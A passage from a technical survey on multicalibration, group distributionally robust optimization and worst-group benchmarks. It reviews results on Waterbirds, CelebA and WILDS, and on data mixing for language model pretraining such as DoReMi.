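2. Add the difference to the prediction for each of those cases, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
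3. Search again, and stop when no combination exceeds the tolerance.

The next table shows these steps applied to the plants, with a tolerance of 1 point. The last column gives the distance from the true risks in squared percentage points.

| Correction | Newer, inland | Older, inland | Newer, riverside | Older, riverside | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 54.00 |
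| Older plants at 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 41.50 |
| Riverside plants at 10% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 15% | 40.50 |
| Riverside plants at 15% | 10% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 28.25 |
| All plants at 10% | 2% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 12.25 |
| All plants at 15% | 2% | 8% | 8% | 22% | 0 |

The first correction makes the forecast for older inland plants worse, raising it from 10% to 15% when the true risk is 8%. The total error still falls, and it does so with every correction. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − xᵢ, and let b be the average of dᵢ over the cases being corrected. The correction changes each dᵢ to dᵢ − b, and

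average of (dᵢ − b)² = average of dᵢ² − b²

If these cases make up a share s of the total, the mean squared error falls by sb². The first correction moved the predictions for half of the plants by 5 points, so the error fell by 0.5 × 5² = 12.5. Limiting predictions to between 0 and 1 never moves them further from the truth.

This also proves that the process ends. When every prediction is 50%, the mean squared error is at most 1/4, and it can never fall below zero. If every correction involves at least a share s of the cases and a bias above α, there can be at most 1/(4sα²) corrections. For s = 1% and α = 5 points, the limit is 10,000 corrections.

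This calculation uses exact averages, but a real algorithm has to estimate them from data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a similar bound with estimated averages. Each correction also changes which cases the algorithm checks next, so if it reuses the same data, it may start correcting chance patterns. To limit this, they add noise to the estimates, a technique from privacy research. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies another practical obstacle, which is that the algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a limited set of values so that each level has enough cases to measure its bias.

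### Where the protection ends

The guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues covers only groups that make up at least a share γ of the data. The number of examples it requires grows as 1/γ^(3/2), so lowering γ from 1% to 0.001% multiplies that number by about 32,000. Adding groups increases it much less, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 50 groups to 438,480 raises that logarithm only from 3.9 to 13.0.

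Other definitions cover small groups but allow them larger errors. Detommaso and colleagues limit a group's average squared bias to α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.0001, a group that makes up a tenth of the data can have a typical bias of up to 3 points. The limit rises to 32 points for a group that makes up one case in 1,000, and to 100 points for one in 10,000, which leaves the smallest group with no protection.

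*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) likewise weights each group's error by its share. It proves that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with about four times for ordinary calibration, which needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. A group whose share is below ε has a weighted error below ε whatever its predictions are, because its weighted error cannot exceed its share.

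The search can also be too slow. A computer can check 438,480 rules, but there are more than 10⁴⁷ rules that combine 20 out of 1,000 features. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, whenever some rule in a class predicts a set of labels reasonably well, the learner must find a rule that predicts them slightly better than chance. Computer scientists believe this problem is infeasible for many rich classes. Practical methods search with tools such as decision trees, so a biased group may exist even when they find none.

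Groups outside the class have no guarantee. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out that nearly any imperfect predictor is biased on some group, such as the set of all cases it gets wrong. Picking out that set may take a rule as complex as the predictor, and protecting it could require perfect predictions. A deviation can therefore remain after the procedure if it depends on a feature that no rule in the class uses.

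### Bounding loss on overlapping groups

A predictor that gives every member of a group the group's average risk has no bias on that group, but it cannot tell the dangerous cases from the safe ones. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, bound the loss instead. They compare the predictor h with a chosen class of benchmark predictors and require

L_g(h) ≤ lowest L_g of any benchmark + ε, for every group g with a share of at least γ

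Like minimax regret, this compares each group's loss with what is achievable for that group. But h does not have to belong to the benchmark class, so it can combine the strengths of several benchmarks. If the groups did not overlap, a developer could use the best benchmark for each, but an older riverside plant belongs to two groups and needs a single prediction that suits both.

For squared loss, such a prediction always exists, because the true probability is best for every group at once. The same holds for log loss, though the theorem requires a bounded loss, so reported probabilities must have a minimum. Rothblum and Yona construct a loss for which no such prediction exists. It combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently, which makes two overlapping groups need opposite labels for their shared members.

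Their algorithm learns probabilities that pass a set of statistical tests, one for each pair of a group and a benchmark. The predictor passes a test if its loss on the group is at most slightly above the benchmark's. If outcomes occurred with the predicted probabilities, no benchmark could do better, so the predictor would pass every test. Training makes the test results on real outcomes nearly match those on outcomes simulated from the predictions, so the predictor passes on real data too. The number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the numbers of groups and benchmarks, but polynomially with 1/γ and 1/ε.

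A weak benchmark class gives a weak guarantee, because if every benchmark understates a certain danger, the predictor may too. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker could exploit this, or could delete the features that identify a group.

### Correcting models that are already well trained

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, corrected finished models using a fairly small set of labelled examples and no access to the models' internals. This improved accuracy for minority groups in image classification, finance and population health, sometimes even when the algorithm had no data on race or gender.

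Hansen and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, with over 45,000 correction runs on five tabular, two language and two image data sets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each and measured calibration error on the worst group, which is roughly the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies. They also tried isotonic regression, a standard method that fits one rising curve from raw scores to probabilities and ignores groups. Four of their results show the range:

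| Model and task | Worst-group error, uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

The algorithm greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple model known for overconfidence. It mostly made no significant difference to small neural networks on tabular data, although the error fell noticeably on mortgage data. It helped in five of six cases among the larger language and image models. But it needs data that could otherwise have trained the model, and the accuracy of ResNet-56 fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression often did nearly as well and required no tuning.

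Standard training may already remove most of the bias in groups that simple rules can pick out. If adding a constant to the predictions for some group would lower the loss, a flexible network can usually learn to do so. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work that supports this argument, although its proofs assume idealized training. The argument is weaker for rare groups, because removing a bias of b from a group that makes up a share s of cases lowers the mean squared error by only sb². For a bias of 50 points on one case in 100,000, that is 0.0000025. The experiments don't test groups this rare, since every group made up at least 0.5% of its data set. The largest model had about 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

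### Deployed systems and language models

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Developers list features instead of groups. The method trains decision trees on these features and on the model's current prediction, uses the trees to correct the prediction, and repeats until log loss on held-out data stops improving.

On 11 public data sets, the method reduced a measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and 10% for isotonic regression. These averages cover a large, automatically generated collection of groups. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54%, 36% and 16%, in the same order. The model being corrected was a logistic regression, so some of the gain probably came from adding a more powerful model on top.

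The results from live systems are harder to explain that way. In online tests on 27 models, most or all of them already based on decision trees, the new method significantly outperformed a simpler calibration method on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 production models, it reduced log loss for 88.7% of them, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a second round with 65 models, it reduced log loss for 80.3%, with a median reduction of 0.9%.

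One of its safeguards against overfitting makes rare dangers harder to pick out. The trees can treat a set of cases separately only if the sum of x(1 − x) over the set is at least 20, where x is the current prediction for each case. If the predicted risk is 0.1% for every case, the set needs about 20,000 cases to qualify, even if its true risk is far higher.

Language models lack a ready-made list of features for defining groups. To estimate whether a model's answer is correct, Detommaso and colleagues formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

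They tested this on answers that Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, gave to four sets of questions. On MMLU, the mean squared error of the confidence scores was 0.137 with ordinary calibration, 0.127 with topic groups, and 0.112 with topic and reasoning groups together. Across the four sets, adding the reasoning groups reduced the error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topic groups alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same.

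One example is much like the table of plants. For 87 answers about computer security, the topic-corrected confidence averaged 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores looked reliable. But in 34 of these answers the reasoning covered several plausible options, and only 50.0% of those answers were correct. The other 53 were correct 90.6% of the time, and average confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Dividing the answers by topic could not reveal that the scores were too high for the first group and too low for the second, because both groups belonged to the same topic.

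## What the benchmarks showed

Most experiments on worst-group training have measured accuracy rather than log loss, using classification tasks with a few named groups. Their results have changed researchers' view of group DRO several times.

### Group DRO with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, on recognizing blond hair in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a network can predict many of them from one word. The smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, consists of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

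The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the language model BERT. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

| Regularization | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, standard training | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
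| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With the usual regularization, every network labelled at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The worst-group training loss was therefore close to zero, so the group weights had almost no loss to act on. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, which this explanation doesn't account for.

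Sagawa and colleagues then raised the L2 penalty by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA. The networks could no longer fit every training example, so the objective determined which ones they got wrong. On Waterbirds, standard training fit the smallest groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

The lower rows of the table exaggerate the benefit of group DRO, because strong regularization made standard training worse. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalty strengths and stopping times for each method. They stopped each network where its worst-group accuracy was highest on validation data (examples held out of training to choose between models). Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average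 accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The same search included a simpler method that draws training examples from every group equally often. It reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, achieving over 85% of group DRO's gain on each. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below standard training.

### Balancing the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, studied data balancing methods more closely. One method cuts every group down to the size of the smallest before training, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. They also used CivilComments, a set of online comments used for toxicity detection. For each method and task, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group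 accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Group labels used in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing classes equally often | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Drawing groups equally often | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
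| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three tasks it averages 81.3%, while cutting the groups to equal size averages 82.2%, even though this discards over 95% of the images in the two image tasks. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its misleading clue is uncommon. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a network needs the rest of the data to learn what the sentences mean. Balancing the groups removes most of that data or makes little use of it, whereas group DRO shifts weight only as far as the group losses require.

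Standard training gave the most surprising result, reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had obtained 63.7% and 47.8% with the same objective and type of network. The main difference appears to be a wider search over settings such as learning rate and batch size, selecting for worst-group accuracy. Against this stronger baseline, group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds was 1.6 points, less than the variation between its own runs. Much of the improvement previously credited to a better objective probably came from choosing the right network.

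The experiments also agree with the theory of why example weights lose their effect. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularized networks, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for sampling groups equally often. It fell by only 1.5 points for cutting the groups to equal size, which removes examples instead of reweighting them.

### Where the error lies in the network

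A classifier's last layer scores each class using a weighted combination of the features that earlier layers compute. A network that mislabels waterbirds on land may lack features that identify the bird, or its last layer may give too much weight to background features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that excess weight on background features explains most of the error.

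Networks trained on Waterbirds in the standard way were also tested on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. A network trained on the usual mixture of backgrounds scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images but 93.7% on grey. Another, trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the worst group and 94% on grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Both networks could recognize the birds, but in the ordinary images the background features outweighed the bird features.

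The remedy is to retrain only the last layer, the technique that Stromberg and colleagues later analysed, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues took this set from the validation data:

| Task | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | With a new last layer | Average accuracy, standard training | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
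| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Compared with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO results, these worst-group figures are within about a point on CelebA, 1.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 3 points lower on MultiNLI. The new layer takes minutes to train and requires no group labels for the main training set. Poor worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information it needs.

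The image networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have had useful bird features from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with small networks trained from scratch on images that combined an easy picture with a hard one. The easy picture predicted the label perfectly in training but was misleading in the test, and the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier trained on their internal features still recovered the hard picture's label well when that picture showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks.

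Some biases also lie in earlier layers of the network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape disagree. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve performance on the worst group, but the retrained models remain susceptible to misleading clues.

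In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how widely the explanation applies. On 12 data sets, they balanced the data either for the last layer alone or for the layers below it. Balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where the main problem was a misleading clue, and by 11.9 points where it was a rare class. Where the main problem was a rare attribute, such as an uncommon kind of patient, balancing for the last layer gained nothing, while balancing for the earlier layers gained 1.1 points. They balanced by class when group labels were unavailable, which may partly explain the weak result for rare attributes. The result still suggests that standard training learns less useful features for cases that are merely rare than for cases with a misleading clue.

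### Training without group labels

To avoid labelling every training example by group, Liu and colleagues proposed a method that infers which examples need more weight. Just Train Twice has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with the collected examples repeated many times.

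A network early in training has mostly learned the easy clue, so it tends to misclassify examples where the clue fails. On Waterbirds, the first network got about 257 training images wrong, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of these errors, compared with 1.2% of the training set. The final network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO.

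Just Train Twice resembles CVaR, but CVaR's worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to how often the set of upweighted examples changes. CVaR reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, and at some points in training these included only a fifth of the waterbirds on land. When they updated Just Train Twice's set every 10 epochs, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs.

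The method still relied on group labels to choose the number of epochs, the number of repetitions and the final network. When Liu and colleagues made these choices by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The two lower figures are below those of standard training with settings chosen for the worst group.

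Idrissi and colleagues found that every method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points when they selected models by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels. Group DRO fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% that standard training reached when models were selected using group labels. Group labels on a small validation set therefore helped more than group labels on the whole training set. Just Train Twice also looked weaker in their comparison, averaging 74.1%, and clearly outperformed standard training only on CivilComments.

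A small number of labelled images can be enough. Just Train Twice kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the 1,199 labelled validation images, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth, or about 60. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, Ghosal and Li (2023) used the labelled images more directly, training a separate network on them to recognize the background. They used this network to estimate the probability that each training image belonged to each group. A landbird in front of both trees and a lake might count 60% towards one group and 40% towards another. Group DRO then used these probabilities in place of exact labels.

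This method reached 89.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 labelled images, and 89.4% on CelebA with 988. Group DRO reached 90.7% and 88.7% using labels on every training and validation image, 182,637 of them in CelebA. The method needs far fewer labels, but someone must already know which attribute matters, such as the background in Waterbirds.

Yang and colleagues found that group labels may be unnecessary even for validation if the network is chosen by its accuracy on the worst class, such as blond or not blond. This rule requires only the ordinary class labels. Across six data sets, it led to a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15 points below when the network was chosen by overall accuracy. The rule works well when the worst group makes up a noticeable part of a poorly predicted class. It could easily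 miss a very small group in a large class, because even total failure on that group would hardly change the class's accuracy.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) presents a method that uses no group labels for training or validation. In the paper's tests, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice, which used group labels for validation.

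### Natural shifts and broader comparisons

Researchers had built Waterbirds to contain one known flaw. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the differences between training and test data arose naturally. Group DRO improved on standard training in only one of them. Five of the results were:

| Task | Measure | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
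| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Ratings in product reviews by new users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Animals photographed by new cameras | Score averaged over species | 31.0 | 23.9 |

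On CivilComments, the test contains the same groups as the training data. The other nine tests involve something new, such as a hospital, a camera, a user or a later year. Group DRO bounds the loss only on mixtures of its training groups, so this bound doesn't cover a new hospital. In the satellite task, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. When Koh and colleagues included some later images in training, standard training reached 48.6% accuracy in the worst region, a gain of 16 points that none of the special objectives had produced. They chose data sets on which standard models did badly under the shift, so the collection doesn't show how common such failures are.

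Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on their 12 data sets and trained over 10,000 networks. In the main comparison no group labels were available, so group DRO treated each class as a group. Average worst-group accuracy was 57.8% for CVaR, 59.9% for standard training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. About 60% of group DRO's average gain over standard training came from one chest X-ray data set, CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. On another chest X-ray data set, MIMIC-CXR, group DRO did slightly worse than standard training.

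The type of problem explains much of this variation. The methods helped consistently with misleading clues and rare classes, helped little with rare attributes, and generally failed to help when the test data contained attributes absent from training. Group DRO also did better when Yang and colleagues gave it group labels for the training data.

On these benchmarks, networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of the cases they assigned to that class did not belong there. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure this error. The result is unsurprising because the benchmarks usually define a group as a combination of an attribute and the correct label, so balancing the groups changes how often each label occurs. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 men with other hair colours. If a photograph of a man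 gives no clue to his hair colour, the right probability of blond is 2%. Balancing the groups multiplies the odds of blond by 48, which raises the probability to 50%.

Weights that depend on the outcome distort a predictor's probabilities in this way, so a high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that the same training would give accurate risk estimates.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on new methods still mostly use the same tasks and older networks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods using ResNet-50 and BERT. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits. On these tasks, several methods that need little compute can bring worst-group performance close to that of group DRO,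 if someone has named the groups and the training data include examples of them.

Part of the original gap between group DRO and standard training came from where the classifiers' decision boundaries fell. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) rescales a trained network's class scores, which trades average accuracy against worst-group accuracy without further training, and then scores each method over the range of possible trade-offs. On this measure, group DRO beat standard training by about 10 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had found a 41-point difference on CelebA when comparing accuracies.

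Pretraining on larger and more varied data also helps. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they moved from the usual version of ImageNet to a larger one, and again with a still larger collection. But weak groups remain in models such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and can classify images without task-specific training. *SAGE* (2025) tested CLIP and related models without such training and raised their worst-group accuracy by changing the text prompts.

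The reason such a model fails can be hard to identify. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined a benchmark of animal photographs on which CLIP's errors had been attributed mainly to unusual backgrounds. Its analysis instead pointed to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar categories. If so, groups based on background would be the wrong ones to protect. Later processing can also change how well a model performs on small groups. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) measured the effect of pruning, which discards parts of an image's internal representation to save computation. Earlier work on pruning had mostly checked ordinary accuracy, which can stay high while accuracy on a small group falls.

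Wrong labels now limit what some benchmarks can measure. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited vision benchmarks whose makers had selected images that models got wrong. This selection also collects mislabelled images, because an accurate model's prediction won't match a wrong label. In one benchmark, between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images the audit flagged as mislabelled. The finding doesn't transfer directly to Waterbirds or CelebA, whose makers chose images in other ways, but it suggests caution about differences of one or two points between methods that all score around 90%.

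Label errors also interfere with methods that look for high-loss examples. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) found that a two-stage method without group labels failed badly on Waterbirds once 20% of the labels were wrong. Using the labels of the most similar examples to correct each label before the second stage restored most of the method's accuracy.

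Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. On CivilComments, group DRO, balancing, last-layer retraining and Just Train Twice all reached about 67% to 72% worst-group accuracy in the comparisons above. Readers may disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and these benchmarks don't measure how much of the error comes from this.

### How rare the tested groups were

The table lists the smallest groups in six of the data sets used by Yang and colleagues. The last column shows how many training examples a group would have if it made up one in 100,000 of the examples in a data set of the same size.

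| Data set | Training examples | Examples in the smallest group | Share | Examples at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 1,003 | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 0.7% | 2.1 |
| CheXpert | 167,093 | 506 | 0.3% | 1.7 |
| CXRMultisite | 338,134 | 574 | 0.2% | 3.4 |

The rarest group is in CXRMultisite, another set of chest X-rays, and makes up about one example in 590, which is 170 times as common as one in 100,000. Results on this data set were also poor. Without group labels, standard training reached 50.1% on the worst group, and the best other method reached 61.8%.

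The number of distinct examples in a group may matter more than the group's share of the data. Waterbirds had only 56 images of waterbirds on land, yet several methods reached about 90% accuracy on that group. A group that made up one in 100,000 examples would also have 56 in a data set of 5.6 million, which is small for a language model. But Waterbirds was a favourable case, because the networks already had good visual features, the misleading clue was known, and the networks could learn what waterbirds looked like from the thousand or so images of them on water.

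Even the best of these results leaves a lot of error by the standards of a safety argument. The retrained networks were right on 92.9% of the worst group in Waterbirds. Suppose a predictor has that accuracy on a group of queries and gives each of its answers a probability of 92.9%. If the true answers are certain, its mean excess loss is 0.26 nats, compared with the limit of 0.01 in the earlier example of dams and chemical plants.

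Safety arguments also concern kinds of accidents that have never happened and so have no training examples. The closest equivalents in these benchmarks are the tests with attributes missing from training. In those tests, balancing the data for either the last layer or the earlier layers lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points compared with standard training.

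## Robust objectives in language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Preference training then adjusts it towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for solving tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers have tried worst-group objectives at all three stages. Some measured the effect on a minority group, but many measured only average performance, and a better average is weak evidence about concentrated error.

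### Tail risk over topics

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, began by showing that adding news to the training data can make a language model worse at predicting restaurant reviews. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per word, so a perplexity of 32 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 32 words. When news made up 90% of the training sentences, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, even though the number of review sentences stayed at 500,000.

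Their remedy applies CVaR to topics instead of single sentences:

1. Sort the training sentences into ten topics with a standard clustering method.
2. Fit a simple model to each topic that predicts every word from the one before it, and use its loss as a baseline for that topic.
3. During training, keep a running average of the main model's loss on each topic, minus the baseline.
4. Starting with the worst topic, give each one up to 1/α times its normal weight until the total weight is used up.

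Suppose three topics, listed from worst to best, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, and α is 20%. The first topic then gets 5 times its normal weight, the second gets 2.5 times, and the third gets none. In practice, Oren and colleagues gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight.

When reviews made up 10% of the data, the method lowered perplexity on them by 5.5 points, which undid about half of the damage. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Both changes to CVaR mattered. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst sentences were often ungrammatical and did not resemble any real use. The model concentrated almost entirely on news when baselines were removed, because news has a higher noise floor.

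Some of the gain probably comes from a change in the probability the model assigns to each topic. At the start of a sentence, nothing indicates whether it will be news or a review. If a tenth of the training sentences are reviews, the right probability for a review is 10%, and on a test made up only of reviews this adds ln 10 = 2.3 nats to the loss per sentence. Equal weights raise the probability to 50% and reduce the added loss to 0.69 nats. Because the topic is part of what the model predicts here, weighting by topic changes the best prediction, as any outcome-dependent weight does. A predictor that receives a query would not gain in this way, because the query already indicates the topic.

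This experiment did measure the loss on a minority group, but not a very rare one. Training became unstable at small values of α, so Oren and colleagues never set it below 20%.

### DoReMi: group DRO as a way to choose data

Pretraining data comes from many domains, such as web pages, books and computer code. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose how much of each domain to include in a large model's training data. They first trained a small reference model on the usual mixture, then trained a proxy model of the same size to minimize its worst excess loss across domains, meaning how far its loss per token exceeded the reference model's. The domain weights followed the usual group DRO update, with a small equal share mixed in for every domain. They used the average weights over the whole run as the data proportions for a much larger model, which they trained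 in the standard way.

On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, a 280-million-parameter proxy model raised the share of general web pages in the training mixture from 11% to 61%. The share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%, while philosophy papers rose from 0.27% to 2.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on test questions than one trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the new mixture took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

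The table gives the loss in nats per token on the worst domain and on average, for three sizes of model:

| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains better than with the default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8B, mixture from the 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B, mixture from the 1B proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
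| 1B proxy, trained with group DRO | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| 280M, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| 280M, mixture from the 280M proxy | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
| 280M proxy, trained with group DRO | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |

For the 8B model, the loss fell by 0.25 on the worst domain and by 0.24 on average. The gap between worst-domain and average loss hardly changed, so the new mixture mainly improved the model overall. The loss fell even on domains that had lost most of their data. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that using the freed-up training for other text improves it on all domains.

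The proxies are the only models in the table trained directly on the worst-group objective. The 280-million-parameter proxy slightly outperformed standard training, but the one-billion-parameter proxy did worse on every domain, including the worst-performing one. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because the proxy's training multiplied the losses by weights, whereas the main models were trained on more examples from the favoured domains. That would fit the earlier finding that oversampling gives less noisy training steps than weighting.

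The excess loss is also a rough measure of avoidable error. The algorithm can overestimate this error because it sets negative differences between the two models' losses to zero for each token. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 nats above the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.2 below on the rest, the true average difference is zero, but the algorithm records 0.1. Underestimating avoidable error is more serious for rare domains. If the reference model has learned a domain badly, an equally bad proxy shows no excess there, and the domain gets no extra weight.

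### Whether the proportions transfer

Later comparisons were less favourable to DoReMi. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains and compared several ways of choosing the mixture. The simplest used equal amounts of every domain. DoReMi beat this equal mixture in three of the six cases, by 0.2 to 0.4 points of average perplexity, and was worse in the other three, by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points. None of the other existing methods beat the equal mixture in all six cases either.

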